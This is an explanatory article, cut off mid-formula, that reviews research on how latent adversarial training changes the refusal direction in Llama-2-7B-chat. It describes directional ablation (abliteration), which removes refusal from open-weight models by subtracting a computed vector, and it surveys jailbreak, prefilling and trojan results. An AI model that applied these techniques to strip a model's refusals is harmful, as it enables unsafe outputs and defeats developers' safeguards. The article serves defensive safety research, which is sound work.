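# How Latent Adversarial Training Changes the Refusal Direction in Language Models

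## What a refusal direction is and what latent adversarial training does

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network to give the right answer while an optimiser disturbs the network's internal activations, the numbers computed between input and output. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines how this training changes the way a chat model refuses harmful requests, and whether it makes refusal harder to erase. In the one model studied, Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions. The LAT model refused no more often than the original when the experimenters removed each model's own refusal direction, but somewhat more often when they removed the same direction from every model.

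Abbas and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. It combines a finding about how models refuse requests with a training method that other researchers had developed for other purposes.

### Refusal as a direction

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long vector of numbers, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. No layer replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$; then

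$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from the current token and the ones before it, while the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works only on the current token's vector. Both add their output to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, traced an example in two language models, where early layers wrote a feature into a few dimensions of the residual stream and later layers read it.

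Many researchers suspect that models store concepts as directions in this space, so that the amount of a concept present is simply how far the vector extends along the matching direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the idea to refusal. They ran chat models on harmful and on harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted:

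$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

The unit vector $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction. To test whether it matters, they removed it. Directional ablation, also known as abliteration, subtracts from an activation $x$ whatever part of it lies along $\hat{r}$:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r}^{\top}x).$$

To see what this does in two dimensions, suppose the mean activation is (4, 5) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). An activation $x$ = (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along $\hat{r}$, so we subtract 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). This leaves $x'$ = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to $\hat{r}$.

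Ablation moves both group averages to the same point, (0.16, −0.12), as it always does, because the two averages differ only along $\hat{r}$. A later layer can then no longer distinguish harmful from harmless requests by their average activations. It may still distinguish them if the groups differ in spread or if individual requests differ in directions that cancel out in the mean. Much of the later argument about refusal directions depends on these remaining differences.

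Arditi and colleagues removed the direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Without the direction, they refused far fewer and produced unsafe text instead. In the toy plane, adding (3, 4) to the harmless average gives the harmful average. Similarly, adding $r$ to the models' activations made them refuse ordinary requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Both interventions changed how often the models refused, which is evidence that the direction helps cause refusal and does not merely correlate with harmful prompts.

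Other abilities changed little. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

They presented their result as an existence proof and thought their extraction method was probably not the best one. They did not claim to know what the direction means. It could stand for "harm" or "danger" as easily as for refusal.

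Later work has also qualified the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found geometrically distinct directions. Safety refusals clustered separately from refusals given because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, describes two further complications. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, any of which can mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing. The single direction is best treated as a good first approximation. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *INSEP*, a paper on defending against ablation, that one direction mediates refusal "to first order".

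### Why it matters for models with public weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter inputs, watch for misuse and cut off customers, as Brugere and colleagues note. It can do none of this for copies of the model that people download and run themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that releasing the weights cannot be undone. When OpenAI found in 2025 that an update to its hosted model GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering, it restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Any safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to be built into the weights, where users can tamper with it.

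Tampering was possible before researchers identified the refusal direction, because further training on harmful examples also removes refusals. Ablation made it easier, since it requires no training and no examples of harmful replies. Arditi and colleagues also proved that a permanent change to the weights can have exactly the same effect as editing the activations. If refusal lies mostly along one direction in activation space, defenders would want to know whether some kind of training can move it away from that direction.

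### Training against an adversary

The usual way to teach refusal is supervised safety fine-tuning. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, Meta collected adversarial prompts, paired them with safe replies, and mixed the pairs into the data used to teach the model to follow instructions. Abbas and colleagues name their baseline, the released Llama-2-7B-chat, after this step alone, but Meta also used reinforcement learning with a safety reward model, and then context distillation, which trains the model to answer without a safety instruction as it had answered with one. The baseline had therefore already been trained fairly heavily, and the comparison with LAT measures what one more round of fine-tuning adds.

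Fine-tuning shapes a model's behaviour on inputs that resemble the training examples. Adversarial training also tries to cover small changes to those examples. Madry and colleagues gave the standard formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). An inner maximisation searches for the small change to the input that most increases the model's loss, and an outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed input.

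With images, a small change is a slight shift in pixel values. Text has no equivalent, since there is nothing halfway between one token and the next, and so researchers working on language models usually perturb the token embeddings. Moving the perturbation further into the network gives LAT. The two objectives are almost the same:

$$\text{Embedding AT:}\quad \min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i^{x} \rVert_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i + \delta_i^{x})),\, y_i\big)$$

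$$\text{LAT:}\quad \min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i^{\ell} \rVert_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i) + \delta_i^{\ell}),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training prompt, as embeddings, and $y_i$ is the reply the model should give. The function $f_{\theta_1}$ is the part of the network up to a chosen hidden layer, $g_{\theta_2}$ is the rest, and $\theta = (\theta_1, \theta_2)$ is all the weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model gives the right reply a low probability. The perturbation is $\delta_i^{x}$ when it acts on the embeddings and $\delta_i^{\ell}$ when it acts on the hidden layer (the $\ell$ is for "latent"). Its size, measured by the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$, is at most $\epsilon$. Abbas and colleagues used Euclidean length, $p = 2$. The two lines differ only in whether $\delta$ is applied before or after $f_{\theta_1}$.

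In each step of LAT, the program runs a batch of prompts through the early layers and stores the resulting activations. With the weights fixed, it computes the direction in which changing those activations raises the loss fastest, moves them a small step that way, and shrinks the total perturbation back to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. It repeats this adjustment several times. This inner search approximates the worst permitted perturbation but isn't guaranteed to find it. The program then holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights to make the correct reply more likely despite it. For the next batch, it starts a new search using the updated weights.

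The toy plane shows how the push in LAT might resemble ablation. Let $\epsilon$ be 1, take the activation (2, 1) from a harmful request, and suppose that refusal increases with the activation's component along $\hat{r}$. The most damaging push of length 1 is then directly opposite $\hat{r}$, (−0.6, −0.8). It moves the activation to (1.4, 0.2) and halves its component along $\hat{r}$, from 2 to 1. Ablation would reduce that component to zero. Both operations shrink the component, but the LAT push is limited in size and applied at one layer, whereas ablation removes the whole component, however large, throughout the network.

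### From embeddings to hidden layers

Researchers had trained image classifiers against perturbed hidden layers since at least 2018, mainly as an efficient way to make them robust to conventional attacks. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the method to defend against failures that developers had not foreseen. Developers cannot search every possible input for the one that triggers a failure, but a perturbation deeper in the network, where representations are more compressed and abstract, might activate the circuitry behind the failure directly. Some perturbed hidden states correspond to no real input. Casper and colleagues considered this an advantage, since training against too many failures might make up for not knowing which ones will occur.

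Their experiments compared LAT, adversarial training on inputs or embeddings, and training under random perturbations of hidden layers. They first planted trojans (hidden triggers that cause a set misbehaviour) in each model, then fine-tuned on clean data and checked whether the trojans remained. On images, LAT gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness to both trojans and 18 kinds of attack not included in training. On a text classifier, the gain over adversarial training on embeddings was about 1%.

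Results for text generation, the case closest to refusal, were mixed. Casper and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat and applied LAT perturbations to the residual stream at layer 4. LAT matched or beat embedding AT at making the model forget undesirable text. For trojans, LAT did better on one dataset and embedding AT did better on the other. Under some configurations, every method, including LAT, left a trojan more firmly in place than before. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than embedding AT and sensitive to the choice of layer. They did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

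They explicitly excluded attackers who can alter the hidden layers. They perturbed activations to prepare a model for unexpected inputs, not to make it robust to perturbed activations. Abbas and colleagues reused the published code and the choice of layer 4, then tested the result against an attacker who can alter the hidden layers. A poor result would mean that a defence built for unexpected inputs did not carry over to this kind of attack, which would not contradict the earlier work. When a model's weights are public, though, protection against this kind of attack is what matters.

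In the objective above the adversary is untargeted: it makes the right reply less likely and does not care what comes out instead. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a destination. In targeted LAT the inner search looks for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful reply $\tilde{y}_i$ most likely,

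$$\min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big),$$

and the outer step trains the model to refuse regardless. The main result concerned jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B-chat. A combination of refusal training, embedding AT and targeted LAT did as well as or better than R2D2, a strong and expensive form of adversarial training, on all measures but one, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. The journal version, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2025), keeps the claim that it beats R2D2 with orders of magnitude less compute.

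Abbas and colleagues used untargeted LAT. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared it with targeted LAT on Llama-3-8B, it was nearly as effective against most jailbreaks. It did much worse against prefilling, where the attacker writes the first words of a compliant reply, and against suffixes optimised to jailbreak the model. The findings of Abbas and colleagues may therefore not hold for targeted LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues also hoped that LAT removes the circuitry behind harmful behaviour, but they left the analysis of mechanisms to later work.

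### Why one might expect refusal to spread out

Abbas and colleagues often describe LAT as training with "noise", which is misleading because the perturbation is optimised against the model. The difference is large in a space with many dimensions, such as Llama-2-7B's residual stream, which has 4,096. A random vector of length $\epsilon$ typically has a component of only about $\epsilon/64$ along any given direction (64 is the square root of 4,096), so random noise would barely change the activations along the refusal direction. An optimised perturbation can lie entirely along that direction if that raises the loss most. Casper and colleagues compared LAT with random perturbations of the same length, and LAT usually did better, so its gains didn't come only from disturbing the activations.

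This makes it plausible that LAT would change how a model encodes refusal. If an adversary keeps attacking the one direction on which refusal depends, a model that also relies on other directions should lose less of its ability to refuse. But the training objective has no term for refusal or for the number of directions involved, and a model could also lower the loss by strengthening its one refusal signal until a push of length $\epsilon$ no longer cancels it. Abbas and colleagues expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, so that no single vector would capture it.

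## How the training rearranges refusal inside the model

Abbas and colleagues compared three variants of Llama-2-7B-chat to find out whether LAT spreads refusal over many directions. The baseline is the model as Meta released it. The other two each add an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The researchers trained one adapter with embedding AT and the other with LAT at layer 4.

Abbas and colleagues ran each variant on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. The harmful ones came from AdvBench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, which contains everyday tasks. One pair matches a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities with a request for three tips on staying healthy. The two prompts in a pair don't share a topic, so their activations differ because of subject and phrasing as well as harm. The researchers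 read the residual stream at the last token, when the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to reply. They computed the refusal vector at layer 14 of 32, which Arditi and colleagues had also selected for this model.

Abbas and colleagues did not include a variant that went through the same fine-tuning without an adversary, so a difference between the baseline and the LAT model could come from the extra training examples rather than the perturbations. The embedding AT model is the closest to a control, since it had similar fine-tuning with the perturbation in a different place. Abbas and colleagues also don't name the data they used for the adapters, though Casper and colleagues had run the training code on two collections of chat replies.

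Ordinary fine-tuning can move the refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse by three methods: imitating safe replies, imitating replies that first reason about whether the request is safe, and learning from pairs of better and worse replies. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the untuned model's and from those produced by the other methods. They attribute this to the training objective and not only the data, though they could not completely separate the two, because the reasoning adds text to the training data and learning from pairs required a somewhat different set of examples. A shifted refusal direction after LAT would therefore be unsurprising. Checking whether the activations have changed shape would be more informative.

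### Where harmful and harmless requests separate

Abbas and colleagues first plotted the activations at layers 1, 2, 8 and 20 using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Each prompt is a dot plotted along the top two directions. In the LAT model, the dots for harmful and harmless prompts overlap more than in the other two variants and separate only in much later layers.

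The overlap is visible even at layer 2, although the adversary acted at layer 4. The adversary is present only during training, so any change in the plots must come from changed weights, and the outer step of LAT can adjust weights before the perturbed layer as well as after it.

Abbas and colleagues took the overlap as a hint that no single direction captures refusal in the LAT model, but the plots can't establish that. PCA picks the directions with the most spread overall, which might reflect topic or phrasing, and two groups that overlap in such a plot may separate cleanly along a direction it doesn't show. Abbas and colleagues also give no numerical measure of separation. Such a measure would not be enough to determine how easily ablation removes refusal, since Brugere and colleagues describe defences that leave the two groups separable and train the model to keep refusing when the direction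 is removed.

LAT doesn't seem to have moved refusal to a different layer, where a vector from layer 14 would miss it. Abbas and colleagues computed a refusal vector at every layer of each of the three variants, ablated it from the same variant, and counted the remaining refusals. They report that layer 14 gave the most effective vector in all three.

When Abbas and colleagues ablated vectors from layers 2 and 3 of the LAT model, every reply was invalid because the intervention had broken the model rather than just removing its refusals. A comment on the team's earlier forum post about the work, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, gives figures for layer 4. About 7% of replies were refusals, 25% were invalid, and the rest were valid replies that did not refuse. The refusal rate at layer 14 was higher, at 17%, so ablation worked better at layer 14 only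 if invalid replies count against it.

Abbas and colleagues suggest that training at layer 4 may explain the anomaly there, but they have no explanation for layers 2 and 3. The two classes may be so poorly separated in those layers that the difference in means picks up something the model needs for every prompt, but they did not test this.

### Two large components instead of one

The main geometric result comes from singular value decomposition (SVD). Each pair of prompts gives one difference vector, the harmful activation minus the harmless one. Stack the 100 differences as the rows of a matrix $D$. SVD finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the rows' total squared length, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. In symbols,

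$$d_i = h_i^{\text{harmful}} - h_i^{\text{harmless}}, \qquad D = U \Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad \text{share}_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions, or components, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ measure how much each accounts for.

In the toy plane, the refusal vector was (3, 4). Suppose two pairs of prompts give the differences (1, 5.5) and (5, 2.5), whose average is (3, 4). Both differences extend 5 along the refusal direction. At right angles to it, one extends 2.5 and the other −2.5. The squares add up to 50 along the refusal direction and 12.5 across it. The first component is therefore the refusal direction itself, which accounts for 80% of the total, and the second component accounts for the other 20%.

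For the real models, Abbas and colleagues report these shares for the first two components; the last column is the remainder.

| Variant | First component | Second component | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.43% | 4.76% | 45.81% |
| Embedding AT | 43.76% | 4.79% | 51.45% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | about 26% |

By this measure, LAT concentrated refusal, although the researchers had expected it to disperse refusal. Two components account for about 74% of the total in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the baseline and 49% in the embedding AT model.

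Fewer directions describe most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the LAT model than in the baseline. The first two components both grew at the expense of the many small ones, and the second grew much more. The first is about ten times as large as the second in the baseline, but less than three times as large in the LAT model.

The growth of the second component is better supported than the change in the first. The first component's share differs between the baseline and LAT models by about as much as it does between the baseline and embedding AT models, which Abbas and colleagues describe as similar. They give no margins of error for the shares and report only one trained model of each kind. The second component's share is roughly four times as large in the LAT model as in either of the others. Embedding AT didn't enlarge it, which makes extra fine-tuning a less likely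 explanation.

The forum post and the paper describe this result in opposite terms. The post's summary says LAT encodes refusal "in a more distributed way", whereas the paper calls the encoding more concentrated. Both descriptions fit the figures, because LAT spreads refusal over two large components instead of one, and less remains outside those two. A second discrepancy is harder to reconcile, because the post assigns the 49% share to the embedding AT model and the 44% share to the baseline, while the paper reverses them. The paper's labels are probably right, since it is later and gives the same assignment in its text and in a figure caption, but the choice affects a comparison further on.

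### What the shares leave open

It isn't clear how directly these numbers describe refusal. Abbas and colleagues don't say whether they subtracted the average difference from every row before running the SVD, a common step called centring. This matters a great deal because the average of the paired differences is the refusal vector. In the toy plane, subtracting (3, 4) from both rows leaves (−2, 1.5) and (2, −1.5). Both are perpendicular to the refusal direction, and so is the first component, which now has 100% of the total.

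Without centring, the LAT model's 54% would largely reflect how consistently harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in a single direction, whereas with centring it would describe how the pairs vary around that direction. The angle between the first component and the refusal vector would help distinguish these readings, but Abbas and colleagues don't report that angle or the layer at which they ran the SVD.

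The shares also don't measure the strength of the signal. If LAT had doubled the length of every difference vector, all the shares would have stayed the same. One could detect such a change by comparing the lengths of the three refusal vectors before scaling them to unit length. Abbas and colleagues propose a different explanation for their results. They suggest that the perturbations led the model to explore more of its activation space and so learn a more comprehensive representation of refusal, but none of their measurements tests this.

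The second component may have nothing to do with refusal. The paired differences contain everything that distinguishes an AdvBench prompt from an Alpaca prompt, so a large component could reflect topic or wording. Abbas and colleagues ablated the difference in means but did not intervene on the second component separately.

Other models have more than one direction connected with refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, one of the three chat models studied in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, pairs of the 11 refusal directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), and some were almost perpendicular.

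Adding these directions to the activations had surprisingly similar effects. Any of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Rates so close to 100% leave little room for the directions to differ, but weaker interventions showed the same trade-off, though refusals rose a little more slowly for some directions. The style of refusal did vary. Some directions produced moral objections, others terse expressions of confusion, and others made the model stress that it wasn't human.

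The directions differed more in their effects when they were removed. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models rarely refused on safety grounds, but they still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in categories such as incomplete questions and tasks beyond their abilities. An analysis with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a small number of active features, found that the 11 kinds of refusal share a small core of features and that each also uses more specialised ones. The shared core may explain why the directions are partly interchangeable.

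The second component in the LAT model might likewise affect how the model refuses more than whether it refuses. It probably doesn't reflect the contrast between safety refusals and other kinds, because all the harmful prompts came from AdvBench. Ablating it alone and then adding it alone would show whether it affects refusal at all.

### From concentration to vulnerability

Abbas and colleagues argue that if refusal lies mostly in a few directions, a single vector approximates it better, and ablating that vector removes more of it. With three models, they could only observe that concentrated refusal and more effective ablation occurred together. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied the link more directly in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

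Labunets measured concentration by stable rank,

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

which is the reciprocal of the first component's share. It equals 1 if a single direction accounts for everything, and 4 if four directions account for equal amounts. The rows of Labunets's matrix were the activations on harmful prompts, each minus the average activation on harmless prompts, without centring. Across several sets of prompts, the stable ranks were only about 1 to 3.

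The proposed cause is that refusals tend to begin with the same word. Suppose training teaches the model to start its reply to prompt $i$ with token $r_i$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

$$g_i = -w_{r_i} + W p_i,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the output vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, $w_{r_i}$ is the one for the desired token, and $p_i$ contains the probabilities that the model currently gives to every token. Training moves activations against the gradient, and so towards $w_{r_i}$. If every refusal starts with "I", every harmful prompt gets a push towards the same vector, unless the second term happens to cancel it.

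Labunets also proved that the stable rank of the table of first tokens is one divided by the frequency of the most common opening. For 80 refusals, it is 1 if they all begin alike and 16 if they are spread evenly over 16 openings. The stable rank of the activations may rise much less, because the other layers and the model's existing predictions also shape the gradients. Llama-2 is a natural candidate for this mechanism because its refusals typically open with "I cannot", as Arditi and colleagues noted.

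In one experiment, Labunets kept the model the same and varied the prompts. He assembled nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, all of which the model refused. The dataset pairs each prompt with a refusal, and the number of different openings among these refusals ranged from 1 to 16 across the sets. Sets with more varied openings had higher stable ranks. On sets with higher stable ranks, ablation removed slightly fewer refusals and caused a smaller rise in harmful replies. But the sets contained different prompts, and the model's own refusals were much less varied than those in the dataset, so the prompts may explain some of the pattern.

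In another experiment, Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings for the refusals. Each copy trained until it refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all the copies had similar refusal rates before ablation. Copies trained on more openings had higher stable ranks, and ablation removed fewer of their refusals. Labunets also measured the effect of ablation throughout training for the copies with 8 and 16 openings. The largest drop in refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

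This is good evidence that varied openings can make refusal harder to remove with one vector, at least in this model. The evidence that stable rank is the reason is weaker, because changing the openings may change other things too. Labunets used few prompts and a single small model family, and tested each refusal vector on the same prompts used to estimate it. Labunets did not ablate several vectors at once, which might undo the benefit. Labunets also cautions that stable rank does not measure how strongly a direction controls behaviour, and compares it with ablation only at fixed or matched layers.

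Abbas and colleagues did not calculate stable ranks, but dividing one by each model's first-component share gives rough estimates of 2.3 for the embedding AT model, 2.0 for the baseline and 1.9 for the LAT model. When each model's own refusal vector was ablated, refusal rates followed the same order, as Labunets's result would predict: 38% for the embedding AT model, 20% for the baseline and 17% for the LAT model.

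The agreement is weak evidence. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so the orders would match by chance one time in six. The match also depends on using the paper's labels. With the forum post's labels, the baseline would have the stable rank of 2.3 and the embedding AT model 2.0, and the orders would no longer match. The matrices also differ, because paired differences include variation among the harmless prompts, which Labunets averaged away. Finally, the conversion is valid only if Abbas and colleagues did not centre their data.

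If the mechanism in OLMo also operates in Llama-2, the replies used to train the adapters, which are unknown, could matter as much as the perturbations. Stable rank also doesn't reflect the clearest change that LAT made, because it depends only on the first component's share, which rose by about five percentage points. It would be the same whether the second component had 5% of the total or 20%.

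## Whether refusal survives when the direction is removed

Abbas and colleagues ablated refusal vectors from the three variants of Llama-2-7B-chat and counted how many harmful requests each variant still refused. This tests whether a model keeps refusing without its refusal direction, which geometric measurements cannot show.

### The test

The test set had 520 harmful requests, including 420 from AdvBench that the researchers had not used to compute the vectors and 100 written by a GPT-4 model. While a model wrote its reply, the researchers removed the chosen vector from the residual stream at every layer and every token. All the vectors came from layer 14. The post-ablation refusal rate is the share of the 520 requests that the model still refused, so a higher rate is safer.

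The team first counted refusals by searching the replies for typical refusal phrases, but found this unreliable and then read all the replies, as they explained in a comment on their forum post. Later figures from Brugere and colleagues suggest that reading the replies was worthwhile. They took 500 replies to harmful prompts from a small Llama model that they had trained with ART, a defence against ablation. A search for 23 refusal phrases found 8 refusals, while a language model acting as judge found 186. Most of the gap came from 163 evasive replies, which contained neither a refusal phrase nor any help. With a different defence, the judge made most of the mistakes and counted 37 harmful replies as refusals.

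Having people read the replies can catch both kinds of error, but the results depend on the readers' judgement. Abbas and colleagues don't explain how they classified evasive replies, how many people read each reply, or whether the readers knew which model wrote it.

A low refusal rate alone also doesn't show that a model gave useful help with harmful requests, because invalid replies count as non-refusals too. This could matter here, because ablating vectors from the earliest layers of the LAT model produced many invalid replies, and the researchers don't report the invalid rate for layer 14. Arditi and colleagues used a second classifier to check whether each reply was unsafe, which helps separate harmful replies from invalid ones.

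### The seven refusal rates

Abbas and colleagues tested seven of the nine possible pairings of model and vector. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Baseline's vector removed | Embedding AT's vector removed | LAT's vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20.38% [16.91, 23.85] | not tested | 10.77% [8.10, 13.44] |
| Embedding AT | 24.04% [20.37, 27.71] | 38.08% [33.91, 42.25] | 13.65% [10.71, 16.59] |
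| LAT | 25.77% [22.03, 29.51] | not tested | 16.92% [13.71, 20.13] |

The LAT model refuses least of the three when each model has its own vector removed, as shown on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Within the left column, and also within the right, all three models have the same vector removed, and the LAT model refuses more than the other two.

The diagonal mixes two differences, because both the model and the vector change from one cell to the next. Changing them one at a time separates their effects. The baseline model without its own vector refuses 20.38% of requests. Put the LAT model in its place, still removing the baseline's vector, and the rate rises by 5.39 points to 25.77%. Then remove LAT's vector instead, and the rate falls by 8.85 points:

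$$20.38 + \underbrace{5.39}_{\text{sturdier model}} - \underbrace{8.85}_{\text{stronger vector}} = 16.92$$

LAT therefore seems to have made the model somewhat better at refusing after a given vector is removed, but it also produced a vector whose removal reduces refusals more in every model. The second effect is larger, so the LAT model refuses least often when each model's own vector is removed.

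Making the two changes in the opposite order gives a similar result. Switching the vector first lowers the baseline model's rate by 9.61 points, and then switching the model raises the rate by 6.15 points.

The LAT vector is more effective than the baseline's on all three models. Switching from the baseline's vector to LAT's reduced refusals by 46 in the LAT model and by 50 in the baseline model, so these figures give no sign that a vector works best on the model it came from.

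### Why embedding AT looks so robust

When each model's own refusal vector is removed, the embedding AT model has by far the highest refusal rate, at 38.08%. Removing LAT's vector from it instead lowers the rate to 13.65%, or 127 fewer refusals, and removing the third vector lowers it to 24.04%. Most of the embedding AT model's apparent robustness therefore comes from its own vector being less effective at removing refusals.

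A vector can be weak because it points slightly away from the direction on which the model's refusals depend. Suppose the angle between the two is $\varphi$. If the refusal signal lies along the second direction, ablating the vector leaves a fraction

$$1 - \cos^2\varphi = \sin^2\varphi$$

of that signal. In the toy plane, let refusal depend on the direction (0.6, 0.8), and let the estimated vector be (0, 1), about 37 degrees away. Removing the second coordinate from the activation (3, 4) leaves (3, 0). The original activation extends 5 along (0.6, 0.8), and what remains still extends 1.8, or 36% of it. If the estimate were 45 degrees off, half the signal would remain.

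This may be what happened with embedding AT, but Abbas and colleagues don't report the angles between the three vectors. A poor choice of layer is a less likely cause, since they found that layer 14 was the most effective in every variant.

Someone who has a model's weights can remove any vector, including one from a different model. For a model with public weights, the most relevant refusal rate is therefore the lowest that any available vector produces. Brugere and colleagues similarly score each defence against the attacker's strongest settings that leave the model coherent. Among the vectors tested here, removing LAT's lowers refusal the most on every model. With that vector removed, the LAT model refuses 16.92% of harmful requests, the embedding AT model 13.65% and the baseline 10.77%, so none of the three has much protection.

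### Two summaries of the same results

The team emphasises in the paper's abstract that LAT models become "more vulnerable to self-generated vectors" than the other two models. It instead calls the LAT model "the most robust out of the three models" in the summary of its earlier forum post, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*.

Both statements fit the table. The abstract describes the diagonal and also reports that the LAT model did better against vectors from other models. The forum post's description is based on the columns. The paper calls the improvement "not definitive", and the post calls it "not conclusive".

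The phrase "more vulnerable to self-generated vectors" can mislead because it suggests a defect in the LAT model, when the same vector removes even more refusals from the other models. The forum post also states that the LAT model is the most robust "when ablated using its own vector", which can mislead too. This is true if all three models are ablated with the LAT model's vector, but false if each is ablated with its own.

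### Which differences could be chance

The confidence intervals describe one rate at a time, and the paper has no test of the differences between rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. A refusal rate $p$ measured on $n$ requests has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the difference between two independent rates has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}.$$

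When each model has its own vector removed, the baseline and LAT models differ by 3.46 points, or 18 requests out of 520. Their standard errors are 1.77 and 1.64 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.41. The difference is only 1.4 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 8.2 points, so the data are compatible with no difference.

The next table shows the same calculation for the other main comparisons. These differences and intervals are calculated from the paper's published rates and do not appear in the paper.

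| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own vectors removed** | | | |
| Baseline model over LAT model | 3.46 | 2.41 | −1.3 to 8.2 |
| **Same vector, different models** | | | |
| LAT model over baseline model, baseline's vector | 5.39 | 2.61 | 0.3 to 10.5 |
| LAT model over baseline model, LAT's vector | 6.15 | 2.13 | 2.0 to 10.3 |
| LAT model over embedding AT model, baseline's vector | 1.73 | 2.68 | −3.5 to 7.0 |
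| LAT model over embedding AT model, LAT's vector | 3.27 | 2.23 | −1.1 to 7.6 |
| **Same model, baseline's vector over LAT's** | | | |
| Baseline model | 9.61 | 2.23 | 5.2 to 14.0 |
| Embedding AT model | 10.39 | 2.40 | 5.7 to 15.1 |
| LAT model | 8.85 | 2.53 | 3.9 to 13.8 |

Removing LAT's vector leaves fewer refusals than removing the baseline's, by about nine or ten points in each of the three models, and all three intervals are well above zero. The LAT model's advantage over the baseline model is less certain, since both intervals exclude zero but one only barely. Its advantage over the embedding AT model could easily be due to chance.

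Abbas and colleagues write that LAT did "notably worse" than the baseline when each model had its own refusal vector removed, but the 3.46-point gap is too small to support that. Embedding AT's lead in the same comparison is far too large to be chance, although it is mostly due to the weakness of that model's vector.

These calculations treat the rates as if each came from a separate sample of requests. In fact the models answered the same 520, and models often find the same requests hard to refuse. A paired comparison takes this into account:

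$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

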